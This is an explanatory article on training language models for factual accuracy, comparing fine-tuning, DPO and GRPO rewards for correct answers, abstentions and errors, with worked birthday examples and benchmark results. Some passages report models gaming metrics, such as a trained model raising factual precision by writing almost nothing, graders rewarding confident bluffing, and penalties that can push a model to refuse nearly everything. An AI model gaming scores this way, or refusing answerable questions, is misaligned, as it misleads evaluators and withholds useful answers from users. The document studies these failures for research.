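# Rewarding correct statements and penalising errors when training language models for factual accuracy

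## How a judgement of true or false becomes a training update

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text and writes by sampling from those probabilities. It first learns these probabilities in pretraining, by predicting the next word across an enormous body of writing. That writing is not labelled true or false, according to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), so the model sees only examples of fluent language. Some of the fluent statements it then produces are wrong, and much of the literature calls these errors hallucinations.

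After pretraining, developers train a model further, partly to make it more factually accurate. A verifier, which may be a person, a program or another model, judges whether the model's statements are true. The developer can then make statements that passed more likely, make statements that failed less likely, or do both. Researchers disagree about whether the second method adds anything to the first. Some argue that a model will keep guessing unless training penalises errors. Others think that a well-designed reward for correct content is enough. Still others would train the model to state its confidence and apply the penalty later, when someone decides whether to release an answer. People on all sides use "penalising errors" to mean several different things, and the arithmetic of a training update is the easiest way to tell them apart.

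### A birthday question

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Birthdays make a good test because nothing else about a person predicts them, so a model can't infer them from a pattern as it can a spelling. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if a fifth of all birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining text, one should expect a pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthday facts wrong.

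Suppose someone asks a model for the birthday of a little-known chemist born on 12 March. The model can give the right date, give one of the 364 wrong dates, such as 3 July, or abstain by saying "I don't know". In this example, before any further training, the model gives the right date 10% of the time, gives a wrong date 70% of the time, and abstains 20% of the time.

### Three routes from verdict to update

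*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced the training algorithm GRPO, describes most of the common methods in one form. Each method takes the direction of adjustment to the model's parameters that would make an output more likely, and multiplies it by a number. A positive number raises the output's probability, a negative number lowers it, and zero leaves the output out of the update. The methods differ in where they get their outputs and how they set the number.

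The simplest method is fine-tuning on chosen outputs, where the number is 1 for everything in the training set. People may write the outputs, or the developer may sample them from the model and keep those that pass the check, a procedure called rejection sampling fine-tuning. For the chemist, "12 March" is kept for training and "3 July" is discarded. This is positive-only training, which makes no direct use of outputs that the verifier judged wrong. *DeepSeekMath* notes that it "does not penalize incorrect responses". Wrong dates still tend to become less likely, because probabilities sum to one and any increase for the right date must be matched by a decrease elsewhere. But "I don't know" can become less likely in the same way.

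A developer can also put abstentions into the training set. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for one of the comparison models in *TruthRL*. They sampled 256 answers to each training question, replaced the reference answer with "I don't know" where none was correct, and fine-tuned the model on the resulting data.

The second route uses pairs. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, each training example holds a prompt $x$, a preferred output $y_w$ and a rejected output $y_l$. Training minimises

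$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, $\sigma$ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the starting model holds the new one back. At the first step the two models coincide, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. It falls as the preferred output gains on the rejected one. Each update pushes "12 March" up and "3 July" down, with more force where the model still ranks the pair the wrong way round. The loss depends only on the gap between the two, so it can also shrink while both outputs become less likely, provided that the rejected one falls faster.

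The developer chooses where the pairs come from. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained five published methods for factual accuracy. One, FLAME, samples several answers to a factual prompt and ranks them by the share of their claims that evidence supports. Another, FactAlign, uses KTO, a relative of DPO that needs no pairs, only a label of desirable or undesirable for each output.

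### Reward, baseline and advantage

The third route is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own outputs throughout training and each one receives a score, called the reward. A score of 0.6 may be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one, so the algorithm subtracts a baseline from the reward before using it to scale the update. The result is called the advantage. The update makes an output more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

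An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate the baseline. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of outputs to the same prompt (64 in *DeepSeekMath*), uses their average reward $\mu$ as the baseline, and divides by the standard deviation $s$ of their rewards. An output with reward $r$ therefore has the advantage

$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{s}$$

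This division is called group normalisation. In the basic version, every word of an output receives the same advantage. This matters little when the output is a single fact, such as a birthday. It matters much more in a biography where one sentence in ten is false, because the true sentences receive the same advantage as the false one.

Suppose the model answers the question about the chemist four times: once correctly, twice with a wrong date and once with "I don't know". Wei and colleagues use a three-outcome reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. The four rewards have an average of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.83. Subtracting the average from the correct answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives (1 + 0.25) / 0.83, or about +1.51. The table adds two versions of a two-outcome reward, which treats errors and abstentions alike.

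| Output | Reward (+1 / 0 / −1) | Advantage | Reward (+1 / −1 / −1) | Advantage | Reward (1 / 0 / 0) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "12 March" (right) | +1 | +1.51 | +1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.73 |
| "3 July" (wrong) | −1 | −0.90 | −1 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| "9 November" (wrong) | −1 | −0.90 | −1 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | +0.30 | −1 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |

The last two schemes produce identical advantages after group normalisation, so the model receives the same update from both, even though only one uses a negative reward. Both schemes lower the probability of the wrong dates and of "I don't know" at the same rate.

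An output's advantage also depends on the other outputs in its group. Under the three-outcome reward, the abstention above earns 0 points and has an advantage of +0.30. If a second "12 March" replaced one of the wrong dates, the abstention would still earn 0 points, but its advantage would be −0.30. The reward therefore pushes the model towards abstaining on questions it mostly gets wrong and away from abstaining on those it mostly gets right.

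When all the outputs in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *RePO* (2025) describes this limitation of GRPO for tasks that are too easy or too hard. It occurs very often with obscure facts. Wei and colleagues give the smallest example, a group with one abstention and one error. Under the two-outcome reward, both outputs score −1, so the model isn't trained toward either one. Under the three-outcome reward, the abstention scores 0 and the error scores −1, which the formula turns into advantages of +1 and −1.

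### The anchor to the starting model

A model trained only to maximise reward can drift far from its ordinary behaviour. The usual remedy is a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the current model's outputs, of the logarithm of each output's current probability divided by its probability under the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which a learned reward is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

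With the anchor in place, one can write down the best possible model for a given reward:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each output keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. For the chemist, with $\beta = 1$ and the three-outcome reward, the starting split of 10% right, 70% wrong and 20% abstaining becomes roughly 37%, 35% and 27%. With the two-outcome reward of +1 and −1 it becomes 45%, 43% and 12%. The two-outcome reward buys more right answers here, and it pays for them partly with abstentions. It also leaves the odds of a wrong date against "I don't know" exactly where they started, at 3.5 to 1, whereas the three-outcome reward brings them down to about 1.3 to 1. (All this concerns one question that the model trains on. Whether the habit carries over to the birthdays of other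 people is something only experiments can settle.)

The formula implies that only differences between rewards matter. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the optimal model unchanged. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 therefore have the same optimum as rewards of +1, 0 and −1.

The anchor's strength varies a lot in practice. *DeepSeekMath* sets its coefficient to 0.04, while many implementations of GRPO set it to zero, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025). The anchor can also fail less visibly. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) includes a derivation in which the anchor's pull fades as a model gets close to always or never abstaining, which is where one would want it to hold.

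### Three meanings of "penalising errors"

Saying that a training method penalises errors can mean that its reward table has a negative number next to "wrong", that the update lowers the probability of wrong outputs, or that the method ranks an error below an abstention. A method can have some of these properties without the others, as the birthday question shows. The table below lists rewards in the order right date, "I don't know", wrong date.

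| Training method | Negative number for an error | Update pushes errors down | Error ranks below "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on right dates only | no | no | no |
| Fine-tuning on right dates, and on "I don't know" where no sample is right | no | no | yes |
| DPO, right date preferred to wrong date | no | yes | no |
| DPO, "I don't know" preferred to wrong date | no | yes | yes |
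| GRPO with 1 / 0 / 0 | no | yes | no |
| GRPO with +1 / −1 / −1 | yes | yes | no |
| GRPO with 1 / 0.5 / 0 | no | yes | yes |
| GRPO with +1 / 0 / −1 | yes | yes | yes |

The negative number is the least informative of the three, because its sign alone has no effect on the update. GRPO subtracts a baseline from each reward, so an output with a reward of 0 is made less likely whenever another output in its group scored higher. It therefore penalises errors even when the lowest reward in the table is zero. Without group normalisation, the size of the gap between rewards still matters, because it sets how strongly the reward counts relative to the anchor.

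Making errors less likely is different from ranking them against abstention. Training a model to prefer "12 March" over "3 July" lowers the probability of the wrong date, but doesn't establish whether abstaining would be better than giving that date. Fine-tuning on "I don't know" for questions the model can't answer teaches it to abstain rather than make an error, but doesn't use any wrong answers in the updates.

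The reward designer must also choose how far an error should rank below an abstention. This sets the answer threshold, the probability of being right above which answering scores better on average than abstaining. The threshold can be set without deducting points. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show that deducting $\lambda$ points for an error gives the same incentive as deducting nothing and awarding $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ points for an abstention. A one-point deduction is therefore equivalent to half a point for "I don't know", which is why the last two rows of the table are equivalent under GRPO. Some published rewards both deduct points for errors and award them for abstentions. KnowRL, another of the methods that Amatya and colleagues retrained, gives +2 for a correct answer, +1 for declining and −1 for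 an error.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) split a reward of +1 and −1 into two parts, one that makes correct outputs more likely and one that makes incorrect outputs less likely, and trained models for mathematics on each part alone. They call the second part negative sample reinforcement, but "negative reinforcement" has a different meaning in psychology. Reinforcement, as IUPAC's glossary entry defines it, always makes a behaviour more likely, and the negative kind does so by removing or withholding something unpleasant, as when a driver buckles up to silence the chime. Using a stimulus to make a behaviour less likely is punishment. Animal trainers also confuse the two, and *Rethinking Negative Reinforcement in Zoo Animal Welfare* attributes much of the confusion to the word "negative", which in behaviour analysis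 means only that something is taken away. "Negative signal" is a safer name for any update that lowers an output's probability because a verifier judged it wrong.

### What to count

For questions with one short correct answer, three rates that sum to 100% describe a model's performance: accuracy (the share of all questions it answers correctly), the error rate and the abstention rate. SimpleQA, a widely used set of short factual questions, uses the same division. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* explains that a language model, given the reference answer, grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

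Many papers also report accuracy on attempted questions, which excludes abstentions from the denominator. The table shows this alongside the other three, all in per cent. The first two rows use OpenAI's figures for two of its models on SimpleQA. The next two come from Amatya and colleagues, who ran the small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 SimpleQA questions before and after FLAME training. The last row is hypothetical.

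| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.4 | 15.4 | 81.2 | 18.1 |
| The same model after FLAME | 3.2 | 11.7 | 85.1 | 21.5 |
| A model that answers one question in 100 | 1 | 0 | 99 | 100 |

gpt-5-thinking-mini gives slightly fewer correct answers than o4-mini, but its score in the last column is nearly twice as high because it declines to answer much more often. Cutting errors from 75% to 26% is a large improvement, but it doesn't mean the model knows more. FLAME shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, with the score on attempted questions rising by more than three points while the number of correct answers stays about the same. The hypothetical model gets a perfect score despite being useless. Reporting the rates of correct answers, errors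 and abstentions avoids this problem, and any two of them determine the third.

Long answers need other measures because a biography of the chemist may get the university right and the birthday wrong. Evaluators break the text into separate claims and check each against evidence. If a response contains $T$ checkable claims and the evidence supports $S$ of them, factual precision is $S/T$ and detail is $S$. If the evidence supports seven of a biography's ten checkable claims, its precision is 0.7 and its detail is 7.

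A model can game precision, like accuracy on attempted questions, by writing less. Amatya and colleagues found this with FAITH, another of the five methods. On prompts for biographies, FAITH had the highest average precision of any model they tested, 0.374 against 0.351 for the model before training. But it averaged only 0.4 supported claims per response, while the untrained model averaged 12. To catch such cases, some evaluators add a recall score, which compares $S$ with a fixed target number of claims. With a target of 20, FAITH's recall was 0.019 and the untrained model's was 0.472.

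Both $S$ and $T$ depend on the verifier. If it finds no evidence for a true claim, it counts the claim as unsupported, just as it would a false one. The same text can therefore have a different precision when the verifier uses different evidence.

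## The case for penalties: an error must score below "I don't know"

People who want training to penalise errors start from how exams are scored. A student who leaves a question blank gets no marks, but one who guesses might get a mark. If wrong answers lose no marks, guessing is the better policy on every question, even those the student knows nothing about.

In a 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues prove that if a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the test-taker is. Some answer to the question is right, so the test-taker must give at least one answer a positive chance of being right. Guessing that answer has an expected score above zero, while abstaining scores zero.

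An exam only ranks the people who sit it, whereas training changes the model, so it is worth checking that the update points the same way. Suppose GRPO samples 64 outputs to the question about the chemist's birthday, of which 32 are blind guesses and 32 are abstentions, and the reward is 1 for the right date and 0 for anything else. In about 92 groups out of 100, no guess is right, every output scores 0, and the model learns nothing. In the other 8, usually one guess is right. That guess gets an advantage of about +7.9, and the other 63 outputs, abstentions included, get about −0.13 each. Added up, the guesses gain 4 and the abstentions lose 4. So the model rarely learns anything from this question, but when it does, the update moves it from abstaining towards guessing. (Part of what it learns is the correct date, which is worth having. The rest is a habit of giving dates.)

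The three-outcome reward of +1, 0 and −1 reverses this, because the 92 groups with no right guess now push the model towards abstaining.

### The answer threshold

Let $q$ be the probability that the model's answer is right, and $\lambda$ the points deducted for an error. Answering earns 1 point with probability $q$ and loses $\lambda$ points with probability $1-q$, so its expected score is

$$q - \lambda(1-q)$$

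Abstaining scores 0. Answering is better when the expression is positive, which means $(1+\lambda)q > \lambda$, or

$$q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The right-hand side is the answer threshold. It is 0 when errors are not penalised, 50% for $\lambda = 1$, 75% for $\lambda = 3$ and 90% for $\lambda = 9$. The table gives the expected score of answering the birthday question at four levels of knowledge. The 12.5% in the second row comes from the first section's example, where the model got one in eight of its dates right.

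| What the model knows | $q$ | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 3$ | $\lambda = 9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a blind guess) | 0.3% | +0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| A little | 12.5% | +0.13 | −0.75 | −2.50 | −7.75 |
| Probably the date | 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| Almost certainly the date | 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

An answer with probability $q$ of being correct is not worth giving if the penalty for an error exceeds $q/(1-q)$. That threshold is 1/364 of a point for a blind guess at a birthday, and 1/7 for the model that gets one date in eight right. Almost any penalty therefore discourages wild guesses, and the choice between 1, 3 and 9 matters for answers that the model half knows.

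The rule is much older than language models. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, which the first section cited on the KL anchor, calls $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ Chow's threshold, after C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections in pattern recognition. A machine that reads handwritten digits can reject an unclear one and pass it to a person. If a rejection carries a smaller penalty than a misreading, the machine should reject when the chance of a misreading exceeds the rejection penalty divided by the misreading penalty. Here, an abstention scores 1 point less than a right answer, and an error scores $1+\lambda$ points less. The model should therefore abstain when its chance of being wrong exceeds $1/(1+\lambda)$, or equivalently when its chance of being right is below $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$.

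He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, point out that a model that followed the rule perfectly would also guarantee its users a minimum accuracy. If every answer it gives has a probability above the threshold of being right, the share of those answers that are right must be at least the threshold. With $\lambda = 3$, at least three in four would be right. They add that a trained model may fall short of this ideal by misjudging $q$ or failing to act on it.

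The argument therefore needs the model to contain $q$ in usable form, and there is some evidence that it does. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements, which show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning. About 70% of the answers to which it gave a 70% probability were right. They warn that later training can make a model less well calibrated. They also argue that recognising one's limits can be easier than answering correctly. In their example, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas a model with a little knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

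### Why imitation doesn't teach a model when to abstain

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in an April 2023 talk at Berkeley that examples of good answers and good abstentions can't, on their own, teach models to say "I don't know" often enough. The talk is also available as a Berkeley News podcast episode, *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*.

According to The Decoder's report of the talk, Schulman described a pretrained network as holding a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it a way to read answers off that graph. If the training set pairs the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi", and the network already holds that fact, it learns to report facts it holds. If another question asks for the name of the film about Han Solo, and that film isn't in the graph, the network learns to produce a name when it has none, even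 though the answer in the training set is correct. The people who write the answers can't tell which case applies, because they don't know which facts the network holds.

Schulman thought that imitation could still teach a model how to express doubt, challenge a premise or admit a mistake, but not when to do so. For that he proposed reinforcement learning, in which the score depends on whether this particular model was right. He was cautious about how well it would work for long answers, which are seldom wrong throughout. The mistake may be one line in a hundred lines of code. The reward models that OpenAI then used were also a poor fit, since they predicted which of two answers people would prefer but not by how much.

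Goldberg (2023) restated the argument in a widely read note and added one from learning theory. A learner who sees only correct examples depends on the teacher's choice of examples, and a careless teacher can omit those that would rule out a mistaken idea. A learner who can propose answers and be told when they are wrong can test the idea directly. Imitation gives only positive feedback, and Goldberg considers negative feedback much more powerful.

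The note also describes a problem that can arise when one model imitates another's answers. The two models know different facts, so the imitator learns to make up answers that only the original knew, and to say "I don't know" where the original did, even if it knows the answer itself.

Goldberg's note supports penalties less than it first seems to. He counts as reinforcement learning any method that uses an outside score on the model's own outputs, which includes rejection sampling fine-tuning, where the model trains only on its successful answers. A model trained this way never has to copy an answer it couldn't have produced itself, so it avoids most of the Han Solo problem, but its lucky guesses stay in the training data. The best argument for a negative signal is the note's point that a model that makes things up will be wrong most of the time, so bad scores for those errors will eventually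 outweigh the rewards for occasional lucky guesses.

Goldberg suggests a very high score for a correct answer, a medium-low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for an error, but warns that this "is not easy to get right". If a model never says "I don't know", reinforcement learning has no abstentions to reward, so the model may first need supervised training on some examples of abstention. Once errors are penalised, a model may also abstain too much.

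Cleaner pretraining data wouldn't remove the need for a later correction either. Kalai and colleagues show this by using a language model as a classifier. They imagine a test set in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random false ones. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible false statements. They then prove that

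$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false, $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the share of test statements that the classifier misclassifies, and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures how much the model's probabilities differ from those of its training text.

For birthdays, the two terms being subtracted are small. Each person has 364 false birthdays, against one true one and an abstention, and pretraining keeps $\delta$ low. The bound is therefore close to twice the classifier's error rate, and no classifier can pick out the true birthday of someone it has never read about. The model must therefore produce false birthdays, even if its training text contains no errors and plenty of abstentions. It can avoid these errors only if $\delta$ grows, which means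 it no longer matches the text it learned from. This is the case for a system that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database and says "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem shows that some later stage has to move the model away from imitation, but not whether that stage should penalise errors or reward something else.

### Most benchmarks reward guessing

Developers do have such later stages, but models still guess. Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on benchmarks, the standard tests by which developers compare models. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined in 2025, nine grade each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which test academic knowledge, SWE-bench, which tests whether a software patch works, and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to mark answers from 1 to 10, and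 judging by its marking guide, an abstention may score below a fair answer that contains a made-up fact. Four of the ten use a language model as grader, which will sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as right, and this rewards bluffing even more.

Benchmarks don't usually supply the training reward, and OpenAI acknowledged in its post about the paper that they don't directly cause errors. The proposed link is that developers choose data, algorithms and finished models by their benchmark scores, so a technique that replaces wrong answers with abstentions looks useless, or harmful if it also loses a few correct answers. The paper argues for this from companies' incentives and doesn't cite records of their decisions.

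The same post compares o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, whose SimpleQA results are in the first section. Kalai and colleagues observe that the older o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but deducting 0.04 points for each error brings the two level. With $\lambda = 1$, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. The newer model does far better by this measure, though answering "I don't know" to every question would score higher still, at 0. The comparison shows that accuracy can hide a large difference in errors, but it can't show that a penalty in training produced that difference, because the post doesn't explain how OpenAI trained either model.

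The version of the paper published in *Nature* in April 2026 adds an experiment on what a scoring rule rewards. Kalai and colleagues gave the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA to four leading models of the time, with and without a safeguard. With the safeguard, a model answers each question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. They scored the results with and without a one-point penalty for errors, and repeated the test with the scoring rule written into each question. Each cell below gives the average score without the safeguard, then with it.

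| Model | Rule unstated, $\lambda = 0$ | Rule unstated, $\lambda = 1$ | Rule stated, $\lambda = 0$ | Rule stated, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

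The first column illustrates the paper's argument. The safeguard reduces errors in all four models but also lowers their accuracy, so a developer who judges models by accuracy would leave it out. Under a one-point penalty for errors, every model scores higher with the safeguard. The gains in the third column are weaker evidence, because the rule there requires the model always to answer, and the researchers therefore changed the safeguard to pick the better of the two answers and never abstain.

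Telling the models about the penalty also helped. Without the safeguard, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22, with no training, once the question stated that an error would lose a point. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, even though the question stated the penalty. They could adjust their caution to the penalty, but not nearly enough.

### Benchmarks that deduct for errors

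Counting errors separately isn't enough to change the incentive. SimpleQA counts them separately, and OpenAI described the ideal model as one with many correct answers and few incorrect ones. But Kalai and colleagues note that developers often report only accuracy on it, and cite Google's launch post for Gemini 3 as an example. Evaluators can instead build the penalty into the headline number. Anthropic does this in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, with a "net score" that gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one.

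The most prominent public test of this kind is *AA-Omniscience v1.1* from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. Its questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. The score runs from −100 to 100 and equals the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, with no deduction for declining. This corresponds to $\lambda = 1$, so answering raises the expected score when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

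In late 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* with a score of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. On an earlier version of the question set, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was first with 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy when it introduced version 1.1 in October.

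The order changes if one looks at accuracy alone, with Claude Fable 5.1 first at 68%. Its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong and left only about 10% without a full answer. Gemini 4 Carbon has an 11% hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis defines as the share of incorrect answers among all responses that weren't correct. This rate and its net score imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and left more than a third unanswered or only partly answered. Claude Fable 5.1 gives more correct answers but also makes over four times as many errors. Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalised, and they would tie at a penalty of roughly half a point per error.

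The hallucination rate alone is a poor guide, for the same reason that accuracy on attempted questions is. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate in version 1.1, at 4%, but it isn't among the top three by net score, so it can't have got more than about half the questions right. On the earlier version, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

A test can be strict about errors and still not score them below abstentions. Artificial Analysis also runs a legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, which gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other criterion. An agent that invents a precedent gets zero, the same as an agent that submits nothing. This rewards careful checking but gives an agent no reason to withhold work it doubts.

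Kalai and colleagues wanted the main rankings, not only specialist tests, to penalise errors, and this has begun to happen. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, version 4.0 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a widely quoted overall ranking, added AA-Omniscience and dropped three older tests. One of them, MMLU-Pro, is on the 2025 list of benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining. These rankings don't show what reward a developer used in training, so a high net score can't establish whether penalties in training work, but the rankings do give developers a reason to try them.

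### No single penalty suits every use

Choosing $\lambda$ is difficult because some errors do more harm than others. In an example from Kalai et al., inventing a meaning for an acronym does much less harm than inventing a weight limit for a lift. OpenAI's published specification for its models ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but does not quantify the gaps. A model trained with $\lambda = 1$ should answer whenever it is 60% sure, whether the question is about trivia or medication. He et al. describe a fixed penalty as a single risk preference, and changing it generally means retraining the model or switching to another one.

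In the 2025 version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for an error in the question itself. The instruction would tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Solving $t = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$ for the penalty $\lambda$ gives this value. At a threshold of 75% the penalty is 3, though the 2025 version mistakenly prints 2. India's engineering and medical entrance exams and the American Mathematics Competitions have similarly deducted points for wrong answers, or given the equivalent credit for blanks, and their instructions tell candidates so.

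Stating the threshold in the question also lets the same model answer more or less readily as required. When the threshold is hidden, a model that answers readily scores best under small penalties and a cautious one scores best under large penalties, and only a perfect model can be best under both. With stated thresholds, a benchmark can use several penalties, so nobody has to agree on a single correct one. An evaluator can also ask the same questions at different thresholds and check that errors fall as the threshold rises, without asking the model to state its confidence as a number.

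This reply works better for tests than for ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely specify a confidence threshold, and that tests without one are closer to real conversations. Training a model to follow a threshold isn't easy either. He and colleagues report the first single model that follows whatever threshold the prompt sets, after earlier attempts had failed, and *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* argues that even one fixed penalty can lead a model to refuse nearly everything. When the prompt sets no threshold, the developer still has to choose a default, and so decide how many correct answers to give up to avoid an error.

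## The case that rewarding correct content is enough

A developer who wants a model to stop guessing can award points for "I don't know" instead of deducting them for errors. Some methods update the model only on a well-chosen set of right answers and abstentions. Developers can calculate when a credit for abstaining can replace a penalty for errors, but they need experiments to find out whether good examples are enough to teach a model to abstain instead of guessing.

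### Turning a penalty into a credit

GRPO makes the same update for rewards of +1 and −1 as for rewards of 1 and 0, as the birthday example showed. The same is true whenever someone adds a constant to every reward in a group or multiplies them all by a positive number. If each reward $r$ becomes $ar + b$, the group's average $\mu$ becomes $a\mu + b$ and its standard deviation $\sigma$ becomes $a\sigma$. The advantage is then

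$$\frac{(ar+b)-(a\mu+b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}$$

which is what it was before. *MO-GRPO* (2025) contains this proof, and *SetGRPO* (2026) checked the result on stored groups of responses, where four such changes had no systematic effect on the updates.

Now take the three-outcome reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and $-\lambda$ for an error. Adding $\lambda$ gives $1+\lambda$, $\lambda$ and 0. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ gives

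$$1, \quad \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}, \quad 0$$

An error now scores zero, and an abstention earns partial credit equal to the answer threshold, so a 3-point penalty for an error becomes a 0.75-point credit for an abstention.

The table applies both versions to the group of four answers from the first section (one right date, two wrong dates and one "I don't know"). Rewards are listed in the order right, abstain, wrong.

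| Reward | Group average | Standard deviation | Advantage of right date | Advantage of "I don't know" | Advantage of each wrong date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / −1 | −0.25 | 0.83 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 1 / 0.5 / 0 | 0.38 | 0.41 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 1 / 0 / −3 | −1.25 | 1.79 | +1.26 | +0.70 | −0.98 |
| 1 / 0.75 / 0 | 0.44 | 0.45 | +1.26 | +0.70 | −0.98 |

Tripling the penalty hardly changes the push against wrong dates but more than doubles the push towards "I don't know". So even in the version with deductions, a harsher penalty works mostly as a reward for abstaining. As the penalty grows without limit, the credit for abstaining approaches a full point. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) awards a full point to any output in which its verifier finds no error, including abstentions.

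The conversion makes published rewards easier to compare. KnowRL gives +2 for a correct answer, +1 for abstaining and −1 for an error. Subtracting 1 from each gives +1, 0 and −2, which is a penalty of 2 with a threshold of two-thirds. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varies the reward $r$ for abstaining. The threshold is then $(1+r)/2$, so $r = 0.5$ has the same effect as a penalty of 3. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) also uses a positive reward, set between 0 and 1, to control how often a model abstains.

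*TIAR* (2026) objects that the usual rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer fix the confidence threshold for answering at 50% for every question. It proposes an abstention reward that falls from 1, when all the model's attempts at a question fail, to −1, when they all succeed. But when half the attempts succeed, this reward is zero, and so is the average reward for answering. The break-even point therefore stays at 50%, and only the strength of the incentive on either side changes.

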